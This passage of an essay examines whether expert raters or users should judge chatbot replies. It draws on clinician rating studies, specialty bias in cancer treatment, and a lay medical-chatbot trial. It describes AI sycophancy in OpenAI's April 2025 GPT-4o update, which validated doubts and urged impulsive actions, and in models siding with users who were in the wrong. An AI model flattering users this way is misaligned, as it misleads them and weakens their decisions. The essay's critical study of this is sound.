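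Choosing which experts to hire is therefore partly a choice of values, even when they are equally knowledgeable. A panel with two psychiatrists like Rater C and one like Rater A would teach a chatbot to remind people constantly that it is an AI, while the reverse would teach it that a referral is enough. Jafari and colleagues point out that frequent reminders may reduce over-reliance but put off people who have nowhere else to turn. People at risk of over-reliance and people with nowhere else to turn might want different panels, and you can't tell from a certificate in psychiatry which kind of psychiatrist a developer has hired.

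Such choices can affect more than the model the experts were hired to judge. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's physician criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. GPT-4.1 did the grading because it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. A grader like this can apply physicians' standards to millions of answers, including those on which physicians would disagree.

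Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical outlook before they rate anything, and separating the ratings by outlook. A developer building a tool for a crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits people in acute danger. The developer of a general chatbot can't favor one outlook in this way, because the next message may come from someone in crisis or from someone casually comparing ways to relax.

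## Biases that come with expertise

A bias that most experts share is harder to spot than the psychiatrists' disagreements, because experts with the same bias agree, and developers tend to read agreement as a sign of quality. Such a shared bias is the term b, expert bias, in the first section's formula.

### Clinicians and polished answers

Developers hire experts partly because lay readers may reward an answer for sounding fluent and confident. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians do the same. On MOOVE, an online platform for evaluating medical AI, at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 blind comparisons between 13 models' answers to clinical questions. They also scored answers from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. The researchers counted −1 and −2 as failures, since these scores mean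 that an answer could mislead someone or endanger a patient.

They then turned the votes into a preference score for each model, using the same formula that developers use to train reward models. These are five of the 12 models in their main table:

| Model | Preference rank | Preference score | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 0.73 | 7.2% |
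| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | −0.53 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | −0.70 | 15.7% |

By the formula, clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS to Llama 3.3 about 79% of the time, although GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. But the models ranked second and third rarely failed, and the least preferred model often did. Across all 12 models, preference score and failure rate are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06). The paper's chart of preference against failures shows a correlation of −0.61, but the figures in its table do not produce that value.

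The paper's text overstates the case elsewhere too. Every harmlessness average in the table is positive, and the only negative accuracy average belongs to the model ranked ninth, yet the text describes some of the most preferred models as having negative average scores. The conclusion contrasts the favourite's 18.0% with a "more conservative" model's 7.2%, but that model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clinicians' second choice.

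Elhassan and colleagues also warn that the models did not answer the same questions. Some had to interpret images of heart tracings, a task on which 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 had no image tasks. The table therefore shows that a model's popularity with clinicians is an unreliable guide to its safety record, but it can't show that clinicians prefer less safe answers.

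The individual votes are better evidence, because the same clinician scored both answers in a pair. The contradiction rate, the share of comparisons in which clinicians chose the answer they had scored lower on a criterion, was 4.0% for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. In another 42.0% of comparisons, the two answers tied on harmlessness, so safety could not have decided the vote. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the answer they considered safer about 93% of the time and the one they considered more accurate about 97%.

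These percentages may make the clinicians look more reliable than they are. A clinician impressed by a well-organised answer may score it as safer for that reason, and then the vote and the score agree but are both wrong. The contradiction rate measures whether clinicians' votes match their own scores, and nobody checked those scores against what would have happened to a patient.

Elhassan and colleagues studied what drove the votes by trying to predict them from different features of the answers. They measured each prediction with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every vote. The accuracy and harmlessness scores reached 0.551, and what the researchers call surface features (length, clarity and completeness) reached 0.588. The paper reports these results as shares of 48.3% and 51.6%, with the other 0.1% for whether the answer refused to help or referred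 the patient elsewhere.

The shares make the two influences look more separate than they are. All the features together reached only 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate shares, so accurate and harmless answers were mostly also clear and complete. Calling completeness a "surface" feature is also doubtful, since an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. Lay users have good reason to want clear answers, so a clinician who rewards clarity may be representing them well. The worrying distortion is an expert believing that an answer is accurate because it is clear, which this analysis cannot isolate.

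Length is the most superficial of the features, and the answers that clinicians preferred were longer on average. Elhassan and colleagues report that long answers also failed on harmlessness more often than short ones (49.7% against 22.6%). Both figures are higher than the failure rate of any model in the main table, so the two analyses must have counted failures differently or used different data. Harder cases may also have received longer answers. The study is fair evidence that presentation influences clinicians, but not that it influences them more than safety does.

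### What beginners find hard

Experts can also overestimate how easy an answer is to follow. The usual explanation is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty people have imagining not knowing something they know. In 1999 Pamela Hinds published experiments on this effect, which she called "the curse of expertise". In one, as the training company OpenSesame describes it, people predicted how long a beginner would take to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time.

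Even an hour's learning might make people worse at judging what novices know. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made their estimates less accurate, because they could no longer use their own difficulty with a question as a clue that others would probably find it hard. Warning people doesn't seem to help. Pohl and Hell found in 1996 that people's own knowledge influenced them just as much after an explicit warning.

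Experts may also misjudge their own explanations. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that people with more education were usually accurate about how well they could explain a topic, but overrated their understanding of topics in the field they had studied most. A lawyer may think a chatbot's reply explains a lease well because the lawyer fills its gaps without noticing.

Such a mistake can make an expert a poor proxy even if the expert has exactly the user's priorities. In the first section's table, the user prefers D to C, which has a readability of only 3 for her, but she would prefer C if its readability were above 6.5. An expert who rates C's readability at 7 will wrongly predict that she wants C.

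Research on contracts seems to contradict the idea that experts forget what is hard. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports a 2023 study by Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson, who tested 105 American lawyers on contract excerpts in legal language and in plain English. Legal language often puts a long definition in the middle of a sentence, and the plain versions defined terms separately. The lawyers recalled about 45% of the content in legal language and more than 50% in plain English. In an earlier study, lay people recalled about 38% in legal language and 45% to 50% in plain English.

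According to Cosmos, 102 lawyers rated the excerpts in a second experiment. They considered the plain versions better overall, just as enforceable, and more likely to win a client's agreement. Gibson and his colleagues concluded that the curse of knowledge does not explain legal language, because lawyers affected by it would have recalled both versions equally well.

Adams on Contract Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* rejects this reasoning. The curse of knowledge is a mistake about an audience, so a lawyer can find legal language harder than plain English and still overestimate how much of it a client will understand. Adams, who trains people to write contracts, also thought the legal excerpts were unusually extreme. One contained the phrase "inter se", which he found in only 21 contracts filed with the American securities regulator in the previous 60 days. Lawyers who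 like traditional wording could easily reject such an excerpt and keep writing as they do.

Adams is right about the first point, since lawyers remembered about as much of the legal language as lay people remembered of the plain English. A reply that takes a lawyer some extra effort to read may therefore be impossible for a tenant to follow, so the lawyer's own experience of reading it is a poor guide to the tenant's.

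The ratings still give developers some reassurance, because lawyers who saw a plain version recognised its merits. Similarly, the dietitians discussed earlier added readability criteria after seeing real answers. Experts probably misjudge beginners most when they write rubrics in advance or guess what a reader will understand, and least when they compare two versions, one of them visibly simpler.

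### Specialists and their own treatments

Urologists treat prostate cancer with surgery, and radiation oncologists treat it with radiation. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000) surveyed 504 American urologists and 559 radiation oncologists by post. For men with moderately aggressive cancer that had not spread and a life expectancy of more than ten years, 93% of the urologists chose surgery as the best treatment, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought that surgery and radiation were equivalent. For most types of tumour, each group was significantly more likely to recommend its own treatment than the other.

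Both groups reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, so disagreement about those risks does not explain the difference. Specialists may see more of their own successes, or may have chosen the specialty because they already believed in its treatment. Money may also influence them, and they may sincerely disagree about which treatment cures more people. The survey can't distinguish between these causes.

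Specialists behave in much the same way with real patients. Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2022) studied 108 men who had seen both a urologist and a radiation oncologist between 2010 and 2014. Surgery made up 79% of the urologists' recommendations, and radiation made up 68% of the radiation oncologists'. The two specialists agreed on only 33 of the men (30.6%).

Differences between patients could explain some of the link between specialists and treatments, since a man who wants surgery may go to a surgeon. *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making* cites a study of 167 patients that concluded that patients' preferences and physicians' leanings both contributed. Delaney and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way because the same men saw both specialists.

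A shared rubric may not remove the bias. *Unique aspects of clinical trials of invasive therapies for chronic pain* describes reviews in which physicians graded the published evidence on procedures such as spinal injections. Physicians who perform a procedure are much more likely to reach positive conclusions about it than those who don't, although both groups generally grade the same trials on the same scales. The physicians who perform the procedure may be better at judging trials of it. But developers who rely on rubrics still face the risk that people applying the same criteria to the same material will favour their own work.

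Suppose a chatbot user asks how to treat early prostate cancer, and raters choose between a reply recommending surgery and one presenting surgery and radiation as equally good. If they rated as they answered the survey, about 93% of urologists would choose the surgery reply, and the 72% of radiation oncologists who consider the treatments equivalent would choose the other. In a panel with equal numbers of urologists and radiation oncologists, support for the surgery reply would fall to between 46% and 61%, depending on which reply the remaining 28% of radiation oncologists chose.

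The mixed panel would still lean towards treatment. Neither group favoured watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if necessary, except for some men with a short life expectancy and a very slow-growing tumour. That survey dates from 1998, and urologists have since become readier to recommend monitoring. But mixing specialties can only cancel biases that point in different directions, and two professions that both treat cancer may share a bias towards treating it. Including family doctors might add some disagreement about whether to treat.

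Specialists' preferences can also affect informed lay choices. In *A simple technique to identify key recruitment issues in randomised controlled trials*, researchers interviewed patients who were considering surgery or chemotherapy with radiotherapy. The patients' views tended to reflect their specialists' subtle preference for surgery, and even the specialists' wording. One patient described surgery as "physically cutting it out" and the alternative as only trying to shrink the tumour. Most said the specialists had no preference. If a developer had specialists inform lay raters in this way and then compared the two groups' choices, the high agreement would measure how well the specialists had passed on their preference.

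### Raters with something to lose

Experts sometimes judge work that competes with their own. The MFA readers, who had also written the human excerpts, were comparing their peers' work with that of a model that might replace them all. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a model on an author's works and generating 100,000 words of raw text typically cost $81, about 0.3% of what the writers would charge for a manuscript of that length.

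The MFA readers disliked the same prompted excerpts that an AI detector flagged most confidently, so the blind format may not have kept a bias against machine writing out of their ratings. They may have recognised the style as a machine's and marked it down for that reason, or they may just have found it bad.

After fine-tuning, when the detector no longer flagged the AI text, the same readers tended to prefer it. They chose it about 74% of the time for faithfulness to the author's style, and by a smaller margin for quality. This is good evidence that they did not automatically favour other writers' work. It is weaker evidence that they were not prejudiced against AI, because prejudiced readers would also judge text fairly if they thought a human had written it.

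To help separate the explanations, the researchers could ask readers after each comparison to guess which excerpt came from a machine, then look only at the pairs where they guessed wrong. If readers preferred the excerpts they believed were human, beliefs about authorship were influencing their choices. If they preferred the human excerpts they had taken for AI, they were probably responding to the writing.

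### Liability and professional habit

Doctors are seldom sued for recommending an unnecessary scan, but they may be sued for failing to recommend a necessary one. Ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid legal trouble is called defensive medicine. If doctors carry this habit over to rating chatbots, they will reward replies that list every possible danger and refer everyone to a clinic, including people who would be better off with a plain answer.

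Some studies find that doctors' choices respond to legal risk. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine* showed videos of patients to gynaecologists, obstetricians and orthopaedic specialists. The physicians chose medically unnecessary tests and operations 17 percentage points more often when they felt at high risk of a complaint or lawsuit. In a survey reported by ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, doctors said that without legal worries they would have ordered fewer tests in 23% of cases and given less detailed instructions in only 4%. Written instructions are the part of their work that most resembles a chatbot's reply.

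Other studies found that malpractice liability had less effect on physicians' choices. *Physicians' personal malpractice experiences are not related to defensive clinical practices* gave 835 physicians clinical scenarios designed to tempt them into ordering extra tests. Those who had faced more malpractice claims made much the same choices as those who had faced fewer. An American report, *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice*, estimated that conscious concern about liability was the main cause of less than 8% of diagnostic procedures. It added that most physicians who order such procedures do so mainly because they believe the patient needs them.

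A clinician who rates a chatbot's reply has no patient and cannot be sued over the advice, so fear of lawsuits should have little direct influence on the rating. But a habit that began as self-protection may survive as a sincere belief about good care, and the clinician would then apply it when rating too. The physicians Ubel and colleagues surveyed, for example, recommended different treatments to patients from those they would choose themselves, and professional habits of caution could explain some of the difference.

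No published study appears to have measured whether liability affects how professionals rate AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from Elhassan and colleagues, who found that knowing whether an answer refused to help or sent the patient elsewhere was almost useless for predicting clinicians' votes. Clinicians who rated defensively should have favoured such answers. However, only a few per cent of the answers did either, the researchers detected them with simple text rules, and the questions were mostly clinical cases that a colleague might ask about. The result is therefore weak evidence of how clinicians would rate answers to a worried parent who asks whether to go to hospital.

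The evidence that professional norms differ from place to place is somewhat better. *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced* describes a survey in which British urologists were more conservative than North American ones. The British preferred radiation to major surgery for cancer confined to the prostate, and no treatment to chemotherapy for bladder cancer that had spread. Both groups trained in the same specialty, so their choices probably reflect what colleagues at home considered normal, and perhaps how each country pays for care. A chatbot trained on ratings from one country's specialists would pass that country's customs on to users everywhere.

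People can adopt some professional habits just by taking on the role, without any training. In a later study, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson found that lay people asked to write official laws also wrote in a convoluted way. The researchers explain this with the magic spell hypothesis, that people expect the wording of a law, like that of a spell, to sound special. Asking lay raters to judge a reply "as a doctor would" could likewise prompt them to reward what they think a doctor ought to sound like.

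### Matching remedies to biases

Some of these biases have a practical remedy, although none of the remedies is complete.

| Bias | Best available remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding polished answers | Separate questions about facts and preference | Polish may raise the scores for accuracy too |
| Misjudging what beginners find hard | None known for the experts themselves, but lay people can take a comprehension test | The cost of recruiting lay readers |
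| Favouring one's own treatment | Mixed specialties | Leanings that the specialties share |
| Having a stake in the result | Blinding | Experts who recognise the author's style |
| Rating for liability or professional norms | None known | Nobody has measured the size of the problem |

Blinding can't do much about specialty bias, because a urologist can see that a reply recommends surgery without knowing who wrote it. Mixing specialties doesn't reduce the effect of polish if every specialty responds to it. Elhassan and colleagues found that surface features outweighed safety in nearly all the specialties they examined. The share for surface features was 66.4% in urology and 57.8% in surgery, although the overlap between the two sets of features makes these shares hard to interpret.

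Elhassan and colleagues tested a version of separate questions. They reversed every vote where the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then recalculated the ranking, and several models changed places. But at the contradiction rates they report, this would reverse at most about 6% of votes, and it wouldn't correct any vote where the clinician's safety score was itself wrong. Dividing the questions between experts and lay users would help more. Experts could judge accuracy one claim at a time, while lay users judged how easy the answer was to follow and how much accuracy they would give up for an easier one. The experts' professional preferences and their guesses about beginners would then affect the result less.

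Telling people about a bias is an easier remedy, but it can increase the bias's influence. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) analysed recorded conversations between surgeons and 219 men with prostate cancer. According to University of Utah Health (2016), 25 of the 35 men (71%) who heard their surgeon admit a bias towards surgery went on to favour surgery, compared with 47 of the 184 (26%) who heard no such admission. Surgeons who admitted the bias also recommended surgery more strongly, so the transcripts alone can't show whether the difference came from the admission, the stronger recommendation or the men's own wishes.

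Jafari and colleagues propose that experts declare their outlook before rating. This has a better chance of working than telling users about the bias, because the declaration goes to a developer who can adjust for it, which users can't do. A user who reads that surgeons reviewed a chatbot's advice, and that surgeons tend to favour surgery, may take the admission as a sign of honesty and trust the advice more.

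## Evidence from released AI systems and their users

Once a chatbot is public, its developer could compare what experts thought of its replies with what users thought and with what happened to those users afterwards. No developer appears to have published all three kinds of evidence for the same replies. Two episodes at OpenAI and one large experiment on medical advice each provide part of this evidence.

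### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day they began restoring the earlier version.

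OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it does not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

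Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody was testing specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

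These testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. They were not expert raters in the sense used so far, so this case doesn't clearly show that experts judge better than users. They also spent a lot of time with each new model, which may have mattered more than their training. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise can't tell from that one reply that every plan gets it. She would want to know this before relying on the praise, but she could close this information gap herself by submitting a bad plan. Some users did notice. One complained of "absurd, unearned praise" in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*.

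The testers also look more reliable in hindsight. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT by then, but it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about most versions, a developer could learn very little from their unease about this one.

The withdrawal doesn't show what informed users wanted either. OpenAI monitored user feedback after the release, but it has not said how many people disliked the new version or how many would have kept it. Only the company has the figures that would settle the matter. Willison (2025), a blogger who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", welcomed the second as much more detailed. The second still leaves out how many users took part in the A/B test and how strongly they preferred the update.

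Some of the changes OpenAI promised would move the decision towards experts. It would hold back a release over problems such as sycophancy even if A/B tests looked good, add tests for sycophancy, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. Other changes would keep the decision with users but ask them better questions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let people choose among several default personalities, and explore more democratic ways of setting the defaults. An A/B test that asked the same people again after a month would be a start, since by then they would have had time to notice the flattery and see how the model's advice had worked out.

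### Whether people prefer flattery that harms them

OpenAI did not report whether the flattering replies harmed anyone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) measured both how such replies affected people and what people thought of the replies. The researchers started with 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong. The 11 AI models tested sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

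In two experiments, 1,605 people in the United States imagined being in one of four such quarrels and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum's readers. In a third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on scales from 1 to 7, when the reply or chatbot took their side.

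| Rating | First imagined-quarrel experiment | Second imagined-quarrel experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore rated the flattering replies more highly even though these replies made them less willing to apologise or change. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

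It is harder to say whether the flattery left them worse off. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict is a reason to think an apology was due. Nobody judged the real quarrels, and Cheng and colleagues explain in the preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The comparison chatbot disapproved of the user's actions instead of staying neutral, so part of the gap may be because criticism made people more contrite. The researchers recorded intentions straight after the conversation, not whether any friendship recovered.

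The ratings are immediate preferences. Each person saw only one version. Cheng and colleagues did not tell participants how the chatbot had been set up and then ask them to rate it again, whereas Liang and colleagues did this with their simulated shop. But participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", a mistake that one true sentence about its design could correct. Saying only that the reply came from an AI might not be enough. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much.

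The better judges in this research were strangers on Reddit, and the results held up when the researchers replaced them with paid crowd workers. Unlike the participants, these judges were not involved in the quarrel. A developer who wants ratings of advice about arguments with friends might therefore do well with lay raters who have no stake in them. Couples therapists might do better still, but the study did not include any.

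### Clinicians and ChatGPT's replies to people in distress

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would respond better to people in mental distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, rating the safety of replies from different models and advising on the general approach.

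OpenAI defined a good reply in detailed guides that it calls taxonomies, and had outside mental health experts review them. A good reply supports the user's relationships with other people, does not affirm beliefs that seem delusional, and notices indirect signs of suicidal thoughts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft can do this, acknowledges the fear, offers calming exercises, and suggests talking to a friend or a professional.

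OpenAI claims a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fall short of these guides. It used three measures, and the third column below converts its pass rates into the same kind of reduction.

| Area | Estimated from real use, against the August version of GPT-5 | Graded by AI on hard cases, against the August version of GPT-5 | Judged by clinicians on hard cases, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 89% fewer (pass rate up from 27% to 92%) | 39% fewer |
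| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 61% fewer (77% to 91%) | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% fewer | 94% fewer (50% to 97%) | 42% fewer |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every area, but they compared the new model with an older model than the other two measures did, so the columns do not strictly conflict. The AI-graded figures probably exaggerate the gain. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. Any different model would tend to do better on cases chosen because the old one failed them. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to evaluate it, so all these numbers mainly measure how well it follows the guides.

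Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. By the formula for paired experts given earlier, the average clinician could match what users would want if informed in at most 85.5% to 88.5% of cases. OpenAI didn't report the share of replies that were undesirable, which affects how far the agreement exceeds chance. If half were undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, but if only one in five was, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28. Like the psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries, these clinicians may have had different ideas of what a chatbot should do for somebody in trouble.

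Users had much less input. OpenAI lists user research among the tools it used to find where risks arise, but it reports no ratings of the new replies from the users they were meant for. It also does not say whether any users preferred the earlier replies, or whether it checked.

OpenAI's examples show why this gap matters more for some users than for others. The person who fears the aircraft is wrong about a fact, and would presumably want the truth once the fear had passed. In another example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the model gently encourages them to spend time with others. This user may know everything relevant about their loneliness and still prefer a chatbot's company. A clinician who marks down a reply for going along with that preference may have different priorities from the user.

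Asking such people is difficult but feasible. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it reported that April. Some of them could rate anonymised replies, and people who have recovered from a psychotic episode could say which reply they wish they had received.

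A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), did test user preference, but in everyday chats rather than sensitive ones. OpenAI had added "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger that the model can consult later. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write them and how long it should use them. In OpenAI's internal tests on the default model at the time, GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries did not make ordinary chats worse, but the test did not measure what people in a crisis thought of the replies that the summaries changed.

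OpenAI switched all users of the default model to the October version, which left no comparison group for measuring the change's effect on wellbeing. It also did not report whether more people contacted a friend, a doctor or a helpline afterwards. Court cases may eventually reveal facts about some individuals, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment until they do. But lawsuits mostly involve the worst outcomes, so they provide little evidence about the typical user.

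The October update may have slightly reduced factual accuracy, which the clinicians were not asked about. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. The change may be partly noise, but it shows how a panel that rates one quality can miss a loss in another.

### Lay people using chatbots for medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) has a control group and a measured outcome, which the OpenAI cases lack. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people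 in Britain to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

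The conversations show where the knowledge got lost:

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came mostly from what people told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message left out information needed for the diagnosis. Only seven of those 16 participants gave more information later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's suggestions.

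The second loss came after the model had mentioned the right condition, when participants chose which suggestions to keep. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. On participants' final lists, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

An expert who rates finished replies would miss much of this. Suppose a participant writes only that she has a bad headache, and the model suggests tension, dehydration or migraine. A physician reading this exchange may reasonably rate the reply highly, because the message doesn't mention that the pain was sudden and extreme. If the reply instead lists four conditions, including the dangerous one, the physician may reward it for being complete because a physician can tell which of the four matters, even though the participant often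 can't.

Rating one reply at a time also hides inconsistency. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A physician who saw only the emergency advice would have seen no problem.

The claim that experts would miss these failures is an inference, because no expert raters scored the conversations. But Bean and colleagues found that other common substitutes for testing with real users also failed. The models' scores on medical exam questions were mostly higher than the results people achieved with them. Patients simulated by GPT-4o named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios they found easy differed from those that people found easy.

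None of this is evidence against physicians as judges of fact, since physicians decided the right answers. The experiment also measured outcomes, not preferences. Someone might still prefer a chatbot to a search engine after learning that it would not make them more likely to identify the right condition, perhaps because it is quicker or kinder. And the participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to read about an invented illness, so they had less reason than real patients to mention every symptom or worry about missing one.

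All three models are now old, but newer ones seem to have the same trouble with missing information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical cases that revealed the patient's symptoms bit by bit. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a short prompt to guide them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which it advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if the message said that relatives had played down the symptoms.

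Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by taking a history. The same paper cites a classic study in which doctors reached the eventually accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients from the referral letter and history alone. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that today's models have the medical knowledge but lack the skill of taking a history, because training teaches them to continue the text they are given, not to notice what is missing from it.

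If that is right, ratings of finished answers may miss some of what experts can offer, as the dietitians' request for follow-up questions suggested. A developer could show physicians only a patient's first message, ask what they would need to know next, and train the model to ask for it. The developer would still have to test the model on lay people, who may tire of answering five questions in a row and leave before they get advice.

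## Whether experts may decide on behalf of users

Even if a developer's expert raters predicted users' informed preferences almost perfectly, the developer would still need to justify training its model on the experts' ratings instead of the users' own. Being able to predict people's choices does not give anyone the right to make those choices for them, just as a polling company that could predict every citizen's vote would have no right to fill in their ballot papers.

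In an invented example, Ruth and Maria have the same advanced cancer, and each asks a chatbot whether to have chemotherapy. Each can expect ten fairly good months without it, or 14 months with it, but with severe exhaustion and nausea for the first six. Both wrongly believe that the side effects would last all 14 months. Ruth considers a month with these side effects worth half a good month, and Maria considers it worth a fifth. Their oncologist would say seven tenths. The table gives the value of each option in good months.

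| Person | Worth of a bad month | Chemotherapy as the patient imagines it | Chemotherapy as it really is | No chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 10 |
| Maria | 0.2 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Oncologist | 0.7 | – | 12.2 | 10 |

If a bad month is worth q good months, the real treatment gives the equivalent of 8 + 6q good months, so it is the better choice when q is above one third. Ruth would refuse it only because she has the facts wrong, while Maria would refuse it even if she had the facts right. An oncologist who applied his own values would recommend chemotherapy to both women, but one who predicted their informed preferences would recommend it only to Ruth.

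### What users stand to lose

A critic can object even when the oncologist predicts correctly. A developer that calls expert ratings the users' "informed preferences" replaces their judgement while claiming to follow it, which is harder for them to dispute than being openly overruled for their own good. If Maria complains that the chatbot keeps steering her towards chemotherapy, the developer can answer that she would agree if she knew more. Her objection then counts as proof of her ignorance, just as Mill could disqualify anyone who preferred the lower pleasures.

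If experts decide for Maria, even when they accurately predict what she would choose, she loses the chance to change her mind in the second month, explain her reasons to her children, and take responsibility for the result.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates whether a system pursues good objectives from what gives someone the right to set them. It argues, mainly from the example of social media, that a system can adopt better objectives and still provoke a political backlash over the right to set them. However, the essay defines legitimacy as acceptance by the people who live under a system. The public might accept expert ratings without thinking about them, or reject them for bad reasons, so acceptance doesn't settle whether using them is fair.

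Developers can reply that users had little say to begin with. The labellers who trained InstructGPT were not its users, so replacing them with physicians would not reduce patients' influence. The objection is stronger when users do have influence and experts replace it. OpenAI has promised to hold back sycophantic models even when users rate them well, which takes some influence away from users, although many may be glad of the result.

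### Knowing best and having the right to decide

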